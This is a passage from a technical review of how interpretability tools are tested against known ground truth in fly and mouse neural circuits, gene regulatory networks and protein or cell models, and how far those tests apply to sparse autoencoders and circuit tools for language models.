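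The published answer came from pruning the same simulator, so Mahdavi and colleagues checked it with 32 new sets of parameters. The 148 neurons produced a rhythm with every set. Removing any one of the three extra neurons always stopped the rhythm, as did replacing one with the matching neuron on the other side of the body. This confirms that the simulator needs those three neurons once the others are removed, but it does not show that a walking fly needs them.

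The result also depends on the task and on how strictly the researchers define success. The published circuit was the only one of its size that they found when they allowed an average drop of 0.05 in the rhythm score, but alternatives passed when they allowed 0.10. When they changed the task, the best circuits they found needed ten extra neurons in one case and four in the other, with three in common.

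Mahdavi and colleagues also compared search methods on artificial systems with known answers. In systems with ten components, removing one component at a time found the smallest sufficient set in all 21 cases, while a more elaborate method that removes groups of components missed it in 11. In simulated networks of 40 neurons with a hidden three-neuron rhythm generator, both methods kept all three neurons. But when each method could run the largest number of tests, the elaborate method cut the network to an average of 6.7 neurons, compared with 24 for the simple one. A benchmark of only the smallest systems would therefore have favoured the simple method, even though it did worse on the larger ones.

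## The fly's compass neurons, whose activity encodes an angle

The fly's compass can test whether a feature-discovery method finds the right variable, whereas Flyvis tests whether a tool can find the connections that matter. Biologists know that the compass neurons represent the direction the fly is facing. They can measure this direction from outside the brain, so the ground truth doesn't depend on analysis of the neurons' activity.

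### A bump of activity on a ring

The compass neurons, also called E-PG neurons, receive signals in the ellipsoid body, a ring-shaped structure of 16 wedges in the centre of the fly's brain. As *Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex* recounts, Seelig and Jayaraman (2015) held a fly's head still and let the fly walk on a floating ball, whose movements controlled the scene on a surrounding screen. The neurons in about five or six wedges were more active than the rest. This bump of activity moves round the ring as the fly turns. According to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, the bump persists when the fly stops moving and follows the fly's turns even in darkness.

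Positions on the ring don't correspond to fixed compass directions. *Coordination through Inhibition* notes that the bump can start a trial at a random location. A fair test should therefore accept a recovered angle that differs from the measured one by a constant, or that increases in the opposite direction.

Theorists had proposed such a circuit in the 1990s to explain head-direction cells in mammals, each of which fires when the animal faces a particular way. In a simple version of their model, called a ring attractor, the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ is

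$$w_{ij} = -a + b\cos(\theta_i - \theta_j), \qquad b > a > 0$$

where $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ are the directions the two neurons prefer. Neurons with similar preferences excite each other and neurons with opposite preferences inhibit each other, so a single bump can sustain itself. The formula contains only the difference between the two angles, which makes every position on the ring equally stable.

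In 2017, Sung Soo Kim and colleagues tested this idea by using light to activate compass neurons in a different part of the ring. The artificial bump replaced the original, and the circuit then maintained it. This would be hard to explain if the bump only relayed what the fly sees.

A second group of cells, the P-EN neurons, moves the bump. They receive signals from the compass neurons and send signals back to the ellipsoid body, half of them one step clockwise and the other half one step anticlockwise. When the fly turns, one half becomes more active and shifts the bump in that half's direction. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* showed how this arrangement lets signals about turning speed update the compass in darkness. Turner-Evans and colleagues found the connections in electron micrographs in 2020, and Hulse and colleagues mapped the wiring of the whole surrounding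 region in 2021.

The known wiring is specific to the fly, and the wiring behind a ring of activity can't be inferred from the activity alone. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb simulated the circuits of the fruit fly and the locust, which differ in their pattern of inhibition (*The head direction circuit of two insect species*, 2020). Both worked as ring attractors, though the fly's responded faster to turns and the locust's tolerated more noise.

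### How a method can break a circle into pieces

A feature such as "this text is in French" can correspond to one direction in the space of activations, where more activity along that direction means more of the feature. An angle can't be encoded this way, because 359 degrees is next to 0 but would sit at the opposite end of the direction. An example with eight neurons shows what happens when a method for finding separate directions is applied to an angle.

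Suppose eight neurons prefer headings of 0, 45, 90, ..., 315 degrees, and the activity of neuron $i$ at heading $\theta$ is $1 + \cos(\theta - \theta_i)$, where $\theta_i$ is its preferred heading. If we subtract each neuron's average, the activity traces a circle of radius 2 in a plane within the eight-dimensional space as the heading changes.

Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. Here it returns two components, with values $2\cos\theta$ and $2\sin\theta$, that each account for half of the variance. Together they identify the plane exactly, but neither is the angle. The first, for example, has the same value at 30 degrees as at 330. Because the two have equal variance, any rotation of them within the plane would capture the variance equally well. A researcher who plots one against the other will see the circle.

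A sparse dictionary, like the decoder of a sparse autoencoder, instead rebuilds each point from as few directions as possible, in amounts that can't be negative. Suppose it has eight directions, or pieces, spaced evenly round the circle:

| Heading | First component | Second component | Active pieces of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0° piece (2.00) |
| 22.5° | 1.85 | 0.77 | 0° piece (1.08), 45° piece (1.08) |
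| 45° | 1.41 | 1.41 | 45° piece (2.00) |
| 180° | −2.00 | 0.00 | 180° piece (2.00) |

Each piece is active over only a quarter of the circle. A researcher who examined the pieces one at a time would report eight features, such as "facing north" and "facing north-east", and would learn little more than they could from examining the eight neurons directly.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Three evenly spaced pieces are enough to rebuild every point perfectly, with amounts that add up to 3.31 on average. With four pieces the average total is 2.55, with eight it is 2.11 and with sixteen it is 2.03. The reconstruction error is zero in every case, so the penalty always favours a dictionary that cuts the circle more finely. Turning all the pieces by the same angle doesn't change the average either, so two training runs could return different features from the same data. (A real sparse autoencoder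 can only approximate the best amounts, and it needs some of its latents for other features.)

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call this outcome tiling. In the more compact alternative, a small, fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the whole curve. They found that sparse autoencoders produce a fragmented mixture of the two, using a language model and artificial data made from known curves and surfaces, not recordings from neurons. On the artificial data, the compact solution was most common when about four latents could be active at once. When more could be active, many redundant latents responded to each point.

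Grouping latents by which ones tended to be active together or to exclude each other was still enough to recover the original shapes. The same approach would work on the eight pieces, because neighbouring pieces are sometimes active together and distant ones never are. The dictionary therefore preserves the circle, but a benchmark that matches latents one to one with true features would miss it.

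### Recovering the ring without being given the angle

The first methods to pass a test on head-direction recordings looked for a shape instead of separate directions. In 2019, Rishidev Chaudhuri, Ila Fiete and colleagues analysed recordings from the thalamus of seven mice foraging in an open space. They treated the activity of all the recorded cells at each moment as one point, then imagined a ball growing around every point. As the balls merge, they enclose holes, and a hole that survives over a wide range of ball sizes is probably real. The data had one such hole, so the researchers fitted a closed curve to the points and used the distance along it as their estimate of the angle.

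The researchers matched the estimate's starting point and direction of rotation to the head direction measured by a camera only after they had finished decoding, and then compared the two. In three of the seven mice, the root-mean-square error was below 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), whereas random guesses would give about 104 degrees. The ring appeared in all seven mice, but the researchers used only these three for most of their further analyses because the others had too few suitable cells for good decoding.

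Principal component analysis often failed to show the ring in these recordings, although it works perfectly on the eight neurons above. One possible reason is that the recorded neurons are more narrowly tuned. If each of the eight neurons responded only within 90 degrees of its preferred direction, the first two components would capture 84% of the variance instead of all of it, and the circle would bend into additional dimensions.

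The ring persisted during REM sleep, when the mouse receives little information about direction, which supports the idea that the brain generates it internally. In deeper, non-REM sleep, the method found no lasting hole. The activity had spread into a cone, with the angle varying around it and the overall firing rate varying from tip to rim. This makes sleep a useful control, because it shows that the method doesn't return a ring for every recording from these cells.

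The measured head direction may be an imperfect ground truth. In one session, the recovered angle left about 6% of the shared variation between neurons unexplained, while the measured angle left 25%. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest that the mouse's internal sense of direction sometimes differs from its real direction. If so, a tool that tracked the internal sense perfectly would appear to make errors when checked against the measured direction. But the comparison favours the recovered angle, because that angle comes from the activity of the same neurons at the same moment.

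Rybakken, Baas and Dunn (2017), in *Decoding of neural data using cohomological feature extraction*, had already found the circle with a related method. Their recordings came from the same seven mice but also included cells from a second brain area. They reported that the decoded angle closely matched head direction. In one recording, they identified 90 periods, averaging two seconds, when the decoded angle explained the activity better than the measured one. They considered drift in the internal compass as an explanation, along with more ordinary ones such as camera tracking errors or cells that follow the mouse's gaze instead of its head. After subtracting the effect of the angle, they found a weaker signal related to the mouse's speed.

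Jensen, Kao and colleagues tested a method on the fly's compass neurons in *Manifold GPLVMs for discovering non-Euclidean latent structure in neural data*. The method fits each neuron with a smooth tuning curve over a hidden variable whose value it isn't given, and compares candidate shapes for the variable's space by how well they predict withheld activity. A circle predicted the activity of the 16 wedges better than a straight line did. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that this is an easy test, because the neurons form a ring in the brain and the bump of activity visibly moves around it. They got similar results in mice, where the cells have no obvious arrangement.

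A harder test is to put shuffled cells back in order. In *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data*, Grande and Meilă (2026) chose seven head-direction cells from a mouse and treated the order of their preferred angles as unknown. Seven cells can be arranged around a circle in 360 orders, if rotations and reversals count as the same. For each order, they built a candidate angle, then looked for the one that went round the hole in the data with the least unnecessary variation. Their method picked the correct order, which would happen by chance one time in 360.

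However, they used the measured angle to select cells whose preferences covered the whole circle, and they built the cloud of points only from cells already labelled as head-direction cells. The test therefore shows that the method can order head-direction cells once they have been identified, but not whether it can find them in a mixed population.

All of these methods had a circle among the shapes they could find. Grande and Meilă point out that many meaningful features don't form loops, and their method can't detect those. A high score on the compass is therefore weak evidence that such a method would find an unknown feature elsewhere. Some methods are also given the variable they are supposed to find. *Modeling Neural Activity with Conditionally Linear Dynamical Systems* reports a ring in mouse thalamus recordings, but its model used the measured head direction as an input, so the result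 isn't a discovery of that variable.

### Sparse autoencoders on neural recordings

Researchers have recently also applied sparse autoencoders to brain data, but mostly where the true features are unknown. Visual cortex is an exception because the experimenter controls the stimulus. *Beyond Black Boxes* (Freeman, Shamash et al., 2025) inserted a sparse autoencoder with 192 latents before the output of POYO+, an existing transformer trained on recordings from the visual cortex of 256 mice, and studied the autoencoder's responses to striped patterns drifting in eight directions at five rates. The transformer identified the direction about 45% of the time without the autoencoder and over 40% of the time with it, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

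The typical latent responded to 40% of the combinations of direction and rate, compared with 90% for the transformer's own units. Freeman and colleagues count this as a gain in interpretability. But direction of motion is also a circle, and we would expect sharper selectivity from a dictionary that cuts a circle into pieces. One group of 14 latents responded mainly to patterns drifting at 270 degrees.

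The comparison with the stimulus was also indirect, because the researchers inferred each latent's preferences from the directions and rates the transformer predicted, not from the ones the mouse saw. As a further check, they showed that a classifier could read from the latents which genetic type of neuron a recording came from, which the transformer had never been trained to report. Removing the latents associated with a variable also impaired the transformer's handling of that variable. These checks show what the transformer uses, which may differ from what the mouse's neurons represent.

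A group at Harvard's Kempner Institute applies a sparse autoencoder directly to recordings. Its method, DUNL, describes a neuron's activity as a sum of brief response shapes, each occurring at a few moments with varying strength:

$$\text{activity}(t) = \sum_k \sum_s h_k(s)\,x_k(t-s)$$

Here $h_k$ is the shape of response $k$, and $x_k$ is zero except when that response begins. In the post *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ba, Matias and Tolooshams (2025) report that DUNL split the responses of dopamine neurons into one component for an event's value and another for its salience, or how much it stands out. DUNL also detected events in neurons that respond to a touch on the whiskers. A person still has to name the components, and Ba and colleagues ask, without answering, "Are these really the ground-truth components/features?"

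The same group next applied DUNL to dopamine signals from a mouse exploring objects in a box (Costa, Matias and colleagues, 2025, *Sparse autoencoders for mechanistic insights on neural computation in naturalistic experiments*). One response shape was enough for the lower part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, while the upper part needed two. This fits their hypothesis that the lower part signals only value and the upper part also carries other information. But they chose the number of shapes by reconstruction error and the stability of the fit, not by comparison with a known answer. In the primate retina, the number of subunits that gave the best predictions was smaller than the number of real inputs, so the number of shapes here may also differ from the number of real signals.

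Artificial recordings avoid this problem. *A pipeline for interpretable neural latent discovery* presents NLDisco, a software package that trains similar sparse models on neural recordings, and reports that the package recovered the known features of an artificial dataset. This checks the package against real ground truth, but only for the kinds of features built into the dataset.

Two other studies trained sparse autoencoders on artificial networks and compared the latents with brain scans. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, matched latents from vision models to small regions of the visual cortex in eight people. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best latent for each region had an average similarity of only about 0.24, and the highest similarity was 0.76. Latents matched to areas known to respond to faces or words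 tended to respond most to images of faces or words, which checks the matches against independent knowledge of those areas. For a numerical score, however, the researchers treated the weights of another model fitted to the same scans as the ground truth. Lepori and colleagues (2026) used latents from language models to explain the responses of eight people listening to language. Neither study could show that the brain uses these features.

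No one seems to have published the more direct test of training a sparse autoencoder on head-direction recordings and scoring it against the measured angle. This test would need at least two scores. The first would compare the error when decoding the angle from all the latents together with the error when decoding it from the neurons themselves. The second would measure whether the method, or a grouping step after it, identifies the latents as parts of one circular variable. An autoencoder that split the circle into eight latents without linking them could do very well on the first score and fail the second.

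## Gene networks with known regulation

Researchers who infer gene regulation from data have held a blind contest with dozens of entrants. The neural circuits described so far have had no such contest. Other researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to artificial networks trained on cell and protein data, and scored the autoencoders against databases of known biology.

### How biologists establish a regulatory link

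A cell copies a gene into messenger RNA (mRNA) and usually uses the mRNA to make a protein. Some proteins, called transcription factors, bind near other genes and raise or lower the amount of mRNA the cell makes from them. A gene regulatory network is the set of links between transcription factors and their target genes. To test a link in bacteria, biologists can add a chemical that activates the transcription factor, measure the target's mRNA, and repeat the experiment in a strain without that transcription factor. If the chemical quadruples the mRNA in normal bacteria but has no effect in the altered strain, the response depends on the transcription factor. The transcription factor could still act through an intermediate gene, so biologists need a further experiment to show that it binds near the target.

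### Five genes built into yeast

In *A Yeast Synthetic Network for In Vivo Assessment*, Cantone, Marucci and colleagues (2009) built the regulatory links between five yeast genes. They joined each gene to a promoter (the stretch of DNA where transcription factors bind) that responds to proteins encoded by genes in the network. They also deleted the yeast's own copies of these genes to limit interference from the rest of the cell. Galactose switches the network on, and glucose switches it off.

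The network has eight links, according to *Incorporating time-delays in S-System model for reverse engineering genetic networks*. In six, a protein controls a gene's mRNA. The other two represent the proteins Gal4 and Gal80 acting on each other. The network's five genes allow 20 directed links, so a link guessed at random would be right 40% of the time.

Cantone and colleagues measured mRNA while they switched the network on and off, and again after making each gene overactive in turn. They then tried to recover the links with published algorithms. The table shows how many of the predicted links were correct:

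| Data | Differential equations | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Switching on | 4 of 5 | No better than chance |
| Switching off | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Overactive genes, in galactose | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Overactive genes, in glucose | 2 of 5 | 3 of 6 |

Another algorithm, ARACNE, finds links without a direction. It did no better than the 70% expected by chance in that easier task.

Cantone and colleagues treat any precision above 40% as significant, but that standard is too low. Five links picked at random include at least three real ones about 30% of the time, and at least four about 6% of the time. So only the top result in the table is more than weak evidence, and it is the best of several attempts.

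Most of the false links involved Gal4 and Gal80. These proteins bind to each other, which mRNA measurements can't show, so the researchers merged the two genes and rescored the predictions. The best result improved from 4 of 5 to 4 of 4. The merger makes biological sense, but the researchers chose it after seeing the errors.

Later users of the network also had to decide what counts as a link. *MIDER* reports that five methods linked SWI5 with GAL4 and counts this as an error because SWI5 affects GAL4 only indirectly. But in the original design Gal4 activates SWI5, so the link is wrong only if it points from SWI5 to GAL4.

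### The DREAM5 contest

Cantone and colleagues expected that an algorithm that beats another on a small network would also beat it on a large one, given enough data. An earlier round of the DREAM contests had used data from the five-gene yeast network, and the fifth round, DREAM5, tested methods on much larger networks. *Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference* (Marbach, Costello and colleagues, 2012) reports the DREAM5 results for 35 methods, 29 from competing teams and six standard ones that the organizers ran.

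Each team received measurements of gene activity from hundreds of experiments and a list of possible transcription factors, and returned a ranked list of predicted links. Three of the data sets had an answer key:

- For the bacterium *E. coli*, the key contained 2,066 links with strong experimental evidence.
- For yeast, it contained links supported both by measurements of where proteins bind and by binding sites that evolution has conserved.
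- For a simulated network, the organizers knew every link.

The organizers disguised the gene names, so the teams didn't know the answers or even which organisms the data came from, and scored every list in the same way. By contrast, when Gerhard and colleagues chose their model of the crab's rhythm circuit, they knew the circuit's wiring and that an earlier method had failed on it. Marbach and colleagues note that papers introducing a method tend to focus on an application where it does well, which makes the method look better than it is.

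*TIGRESS* (Haury, Mordelet and colleagues, 2012) gives the scores of the top three entries and two standard methods. The precision score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to the average precision used for the microprocessor.

| Method | Precision score: simulated | *E. coli* | Yeast | AUROC: simulated | *E. coli* | Yeast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENIE3 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
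| ANOVerence | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| TIGRESS | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| CLR (standard) | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| ARACNE (standard) | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

All five methods did far better on the simulated network than on *E. coli*, and they barely beat chance on yeast. The simulated network used the known wiring of *E. coli* with 10% random links added, so differences in wiring probably explain little of the gap between the simulated and *E. coli* results. More likely reasons are that the simulator produced simpler data than a living cell does and that every link in the simulated network was known.

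The methods rely on a transcription factor's mRNA rising and falling with that of its targets, which Marbach and colleagues found to be true in *E. coli* but not in yeast. Yeast cells control much of a protein's activity after making the mRNA, so mRNA measurements alone may not show which genes a transcription factor regulates. The yeast answer key may also have been less complete than the one for *E. coli*.

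Performance on a simulated network was a poor guide for tuning a method. After the contest, Haury and colleagues adjusted TIGRESS to do as well as possible on the simulated network. Its precision score there rose from 0.301 to 0.320, but it fell from 0.069 to 0.066 on *E. coli* and stayed at 0.020 on yeast. The real networks needed a very different setting.

The common scoring also had the weakness that one network could dominate a method's total. The organizers converted each result into the probability that a random list would do as well, and the score was roughly the number of zeros after the decimal point. They then averaged the scores for the three networks. GENIE3 won with 105 for the simulated network, 15 for *E. coli* and 1 for yeast, so 87% of its total came from the simulation. ANOVerence came second with 54, 46 and 2, and would have easily beaten GENIE3 on *E. coli* and yeast alone.

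### Pooling the predictions

No method was best on every network, so Marbach and colleagues combined the teams' lists by averaging each possible link's rank across them. Compared with the 35 individual methods, the combined list ranked first on the simulated network, third on *E. coli* and sixth on yeast. Combining lists is useful when the true network is unknown, because nobody can tell in advance which method will suit a new organism. The review *Data- and knowledge-based modeling of gene regulatory networks* reports that pooled predictions had matched the best individual entries since the second DREAM contest.

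Pooling works because different types of method make different mistakes. Suppose gene A regulates B, and B regulates C. The activity of A and C will be correlated, so methods based on correlation or mutual information tend to report a false link from A to C. Regression methods select a small set of regulators that predicts C's activity, and they can leave out A because B already explains it. But if A also regulates C directly, they can miss that real link for the same reason. Pooling three methods of different types therefore worked better than pooling three similar ones.

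Pooling can't correct a mistake that most methods make or supply information missing from the data. *ComHub* used the pooled DREAM5 predictions to estimate how many targets each transcription factor has. The estimates correlated with the answer key at 0.71 for the simulated network but only 0.38 for *E. coli*.

### New links and an incomplete answer key

Marbach and colleagues also tested predictions that the answer key could not confirm or rule out. They chose 53 links from the pooled *E. coli* list, between five transcription factors and their predicted targets, that were not in the database. The chemical test described above supported 23 of the 53 links (43%), though some of these could be indirect.

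The success rate varied by transcription factor. For purR, which controls a basic process that was active in many of the recorded experiments, the researchers confirmed 10 of 12 links. For rhaR, which controls the breakdown of the sugar rhamnose, they confirmed none, and no recorded experiment had tested rhamnose breakdown. The lack of relevant experiments can't fully explain the difference, because the researchers confirmed four of seven links for the copper regulator cueR even though no recorded experiment had tested copper regulation.

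An incomplete answer key can distort a tool's score. The contest ignored genes for which the key had no links, but for all other genes it counted a predicted link as false if it was missing from the key. Suppose one tool predicts ten links, of which six are in the key and four are false, while another predicts ten real links, of which only five are in the key. The first tool scores 60% and the second 50%, even though all of the second tool's predictions are correct.

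The pooled *E. coli* network had an estimated precision of 50% at the cutoff Marbach and colleagues used. If 43% of the predictions counted as false were real, the true precision would be about 72% (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.43). This correction is rough because the five transcription factors were not a random sample. Recall can also be misleading, because if biologists found the easiest links first, a tool could recover most of the links in the answer key and still miss most of the real ones.

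### Matching features with protein annotations

Researchers who compare sparse autoencoders with biological databases face the same problem and a second one. The databases describe cells and proteins, while the autoencoders analyse artificial networks trained on data about them. A low score could mean that the autoencoder failed, the network never learned the biology, or the database is incomplete.

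Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, studied a small version of ESM-2, a language model that learns to predict hidden amino acids in a protein from the rest of the chain. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each of its six layers, expanding 320 units into 10,240 latents. They then compared the latents with 433 concepts from the protein database Swiss-Prot, such as binding sites and domains (distinct regions of a protein). Their score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

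$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A latent can be more specific than the database's label. One latent was active at two positions in a type of domain that is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was 1 but its recall was 0.011, so its $F_1$ was 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the latent was active anywhere inside it, which raised recall and $F_1$ to 1. This is a sensible way to identify a specialized latent, but a high score no longer means the latent covers the whole domain.

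Up to 2,548 latents per layer had an $F_1$ above 0.5 with some concept, compared with at most 46 of the original units. Part of the difference comes from having 32 times as many latents as units, since these counts are about 25% of the latents and 14% of the units. The latents also matched up to 143 distinct concepts, compared with 15 for the units. This is better evidence, although a larger set also has more chances to produce a match.

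Simon and Zou also ran the analysis on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. None of its latents matched a Swiss-Prot concept, though hundreds responded to a particular type of amino acid. The matches with more complex concepts therefore depend on what the model learned, while a latent for a single amino acid may reflect only the input.

Swiss-Prot labels matched fewer than 20% of the latents, and some apparent mistakes turned out to be gaps in the database. One latent responded strongly to a protein with no label for a pattern called a Nudix box, although every other protein that strongly activated the latent had that label. Another database, InterPro, confirmed that the protein contains the pattern.

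*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) later applied the same scoring to a much larger version of ESM-2 and matched latents with 233 of 476 concepts. The small version had matches for 72 or 95, depending on the type of autoencoder. The autoencoders for both models had the same number of latents, so the score depends heavily on the model, and a benchmark can compare two autoencoders fairly only if they analyse the same model.

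### Known regulation in a model of cells

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, applied sparse autoencoders to Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on gene activity in tens of millions of cells. The autoencoders produced 82,525 latents for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. For each latent, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most and searched five databases for gene groups that contained more of these genes than expected by chance. He found at least one such group for 52% of Geneformer's latents and 31% of scGPT's.

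Many of these databases group genes that work together, and such genes are often active together. A latent could therefore match a group without representing which gene controls which. To test for regulation, Kendiukhov gave Geneformer data from cells in which experimenters had reduced the activity of one gene at a time. In 92 of 100 cases, at least one latent responded. But the responding latents matched the known targets of only 3 of 48 transcription factors, far below the study's goal of 30%.

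Kendiukhov then retrained the autoencoders on cells from more tissues, which raised the number from three to five. None of the original three was among the five, so the small improvement may be due to chance. Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer, not in the autoencoders. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it changed the autoencoders' training data but not their design or the database of known targets used to check the results. Kendiukhov acknowledges that this database covers only a fraction of the real targets. There were also few chances to find a match, since an average of only 2.5 latents responded to each altered gene.

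### Whether the model uses a matched feature

A match with an annotation doesn't show that the model uses the feature. The review *From conservation scores to language models* makes this point about attention, which transformers use to combine information from different positions. Attention in protein models often connects amino acids that are close in the folded protein, but this doesn't prove that the models rely on the protein's structure to make predictions.

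Showing that a model uses a feature requires an intervention. Simon and Zou examined three latents that respond to a repeating pattern in collagen-like proteins, where every third amino acid is glycine. Increasing these latents at one glycine made the model more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Changing latents that respond to glycine in general affected only the position where they were changed. This is good evidence that the model can use the repeating pattern, but it covers only three latents and a simple sequence.

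In Geneformer, Kendiukhov removed 50 annotated latents one at a time and compared the effects on genes inside and outside each latent's annotated group. The typical effect was 2.36 times as large for genes in the group. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because we would expect a larger effect on those genes even if the model didn't treat them as a group. Kendiukhov had chosen the annotations from the genes that activated each latent most, and removing a latent directly changes the model's activity only at genes where that latent is active. A better control would make an equally large random change at the same genes. In scGPT the ratio was 0.98, but that test used artificial gene activity levels, so it may have missed real effects.

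Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, removed each of 4,065 latents, annotated or not, in one layer of Geneformer and measured the effects on latents in three later layers. An earlier map of these effects had covered only 30 well-annotated latents in that layer. The new map contained 1,393,850 connections, and 72 latents (1.8%) had more than 1,000 each.

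Of the 20 most connected latents in Kendiukhov's circuit, 8 had no annotation. Chance would put about nine there, because 46% of all the latents had no annotation. The two most connected latents were both annotated. These results don't support Kendiukhov's conclusion that unannotated latents dominate the circuit, but they do support the narrower warning that researchers who study only annotated latents will miss some of the most influential ones.

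Kendiukhov also removed latents in groups of three, mostly from the same biological pathway. The combined effect was typically about 59% of the sum of the separate effects. The latents' effects overlapped, so adding up single ablations would exaggerate the group's contribution. Kendiukhov calls this redundancy, but these latents don't behave like backup components, which have a larger effect when removed together than the sum of their separate effects.

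## How far these tests carry over to language models

The table gives one scored method from each of the ten cases.

| Case | What researchers knew | How they knew it | Method they scored | Result | Did the analysts know the answer beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessor | Every part, connection and function | Engineers designed it | Granger causality | Average precision 0.13 (chance about 0.01) | Yes |
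| Trained artificial networks | The target network's architecture | They built it | Linear regression between layers | Right architecture first for most layers | Yes |
| Crab's stomach rhythm | Which of six connections is absent | Recordings and killing single cells | Point-process model | Absent connection weakest in 4 of 4 crabs | Yes |
| Roundworm | Wiring and signal maps | Electron microscopy, stimulation with light | Diffusion scores | AUROC 0.58 (wiring) and 0.64 (signals) | The maps were public, but the analysts chose their settings without them |
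| Retina: a neuron's inputs | Receptive fields of 17 bipolar cells | Electrode recordings | Matrix factorization | 9 of 17 cells matched | The inference did not use the bipolar recordings |
| Retina: direction of motion | Which contacts are synapses | Electron microscopy | Counting every touch as a synapse | Precision 24% | Yes |
| Fly: direction of motion | The first direction-selective cells and their inputs | Recording, silencing, electron microscopy | A model based on a beetle's turning | Right about the comparison, wrong about the number of inputs | No |
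| Flyvis | The effect of replacing each connection class | Simulation | Attribution patching | Rank correlation 0.87 with matched replacement, 0.13 without | No, and the researcher had predicted a worse result |
| Compass neurons | The direction the animal faces | A camera | Fitting a closed curve to mouse recordings | Error below about 29° in 3 of 7 mice | They expected a ring, but used the measured angle only after decoding |
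| Gene networks | Links between genes | Experiments, or a simulator's settings | The contest winner, GENIE3 | Precision score 0.29 (simulated), 0.09 (*E. coli*), 0.02 (yeast) | No, the organizers disguised the genes |

Only the gene contest had organizers who kept the answers from the analysts.

### Matrix factorization on the chip and in the retina

Matrix factorization found real inputs in the retina, but on the microprocessor it found little beyond the clock and a read-write signal. The method assumes that the data are sums of a few parts. This is roughly true of a ganglion cell, which adds up the outputs of its bipolar cells, but not of a chip made of logic gates.

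For example, suppose we record an adder's two input bits and its sum bit, but not its carry. If only the first input is 1, the recording is (1, 0, 1), and if only the second is 1, it is (0, 1, 1). If both are 1, additive activity would give (1, 1, 2), but the adder gives (1, 1, 0). Rebuilding all three recordings takes more than two parts.

The random checkerboards in the retina experiment also made the pixels vary independently, so any pattern before a spike had to come from the cell. Jonas and Kording did not randomize the chip's activity, so many transistors switched together just because they followed the same clock.

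A sparse autoencoder also assumes that activity is a sum of parts. Nobody randomizes which features appear together in ordinary text, so the data it gets from a language model resemble the chip's data in that respect. The success of the method used on the retina is therefore weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder will work on a language model.

### From a known circuit to a language model

When a tool recovers a known biological circuit, researchers can trust it on a language model only if the conditions that made it work in the animal also hold in the model.

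One difference is scale. The crab test had six possible connections, and flyvis has 604 connection classes. In *MIB*, a benchmark for language models, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) could run exact activation patching on individual connections only in their smaller models, because it takes too long in larger ones. The best tool can also change with size, as it did in Mahdavi and colleagues' artificial systems.

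Biologists can also rely on cell types. An Mi9 cell has the same kind of connections in every column of the fly's eye, so a result from one cell applies to hundreds of others. A language model has no such labels, and where it holds a piece of information can depend on the input. In multiple-choice questions, for example, the correct answer's position changes with the length of the question. Mueller and colleagues therefore let a tool choose a different position for each input. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* cites evidence that a model's algorithm can stay fairly consistent during training while the components that carry it out change.

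Superposition is a more serious obstacle, because none of the biological circuits used as ground truth is known to store more features than it has neurons. The compass uses many neurons to represent one angle. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) offers a theory of when single neurons represent single variables in networks trained to classify inputs that depend on hidden variables. Under its assumptions, each neuron represents one variable if the network has exactly as many neurons as variables, its activity can't be negative, and it minimizes total activity. If there are fewer neurons than the labels require, the best representation is generally a nonlinear distortion of the variables, which a sparse autoencoder's linear decoder can't undo. Between these cases, neurons can hold mixtures of variables that a sparse method can still separate. Testing a tool on selective neurons doesn't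 establish whether it can separate such mixtures.

In one respect, an animal circuit is a better stand-in for a language model than the chip is, because evolution and training can both produce backups, whereas engineers gave each part of the chip one job. Ganglion cells have a second way of computing direction, and later components of a language model can partly compensate for a missing earlier one.

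Noise and missing data make biological tests harder. Researchers can record every unit of a language model and repeat a run exactly, so a tool's low score on the slow worm recordings could reflect a problem that doesn't exist in a language model. The reference answers for biological tests can also be incomplete, as in the gene contest.

Some direct evidence suggests that tool rankings may not carry over from flyvis to language models. In flyvis, attribution patching with the plain gradient predicted the effects of replacing connections better than integrated gradients did. Mueller and colleagues found that a version of integrated gradients had the best average performance on language models. The two studies used different versions of the method and different scores, so their results don't clearly contradict each other. Still, a researcher who used the flyvis ranking to choose between these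 tools for a language model would probably have chosen the worse one.

### Whether failure on an easy system counts

*SynthSAEBench* applies Lazebnik's argument about failure on simple systems to artificial data. This data is designed to satisfy the assumption behind sparse autoencoders, that features are directions in activation space, so a method that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model.

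A tool's failure on a test system carries over to language models only if the test system is easier in the respect that caused the failure. Granger causality found a false connection in the crab circuit because the pacemaker is regular. Language models have no such pacemaker, so this failure is weak evidence about how the method would perform on them. The linear version also failed to detect how an adder's inputs affect its sum bit, which is more relevant because language models also combine inputs nonlinearly.

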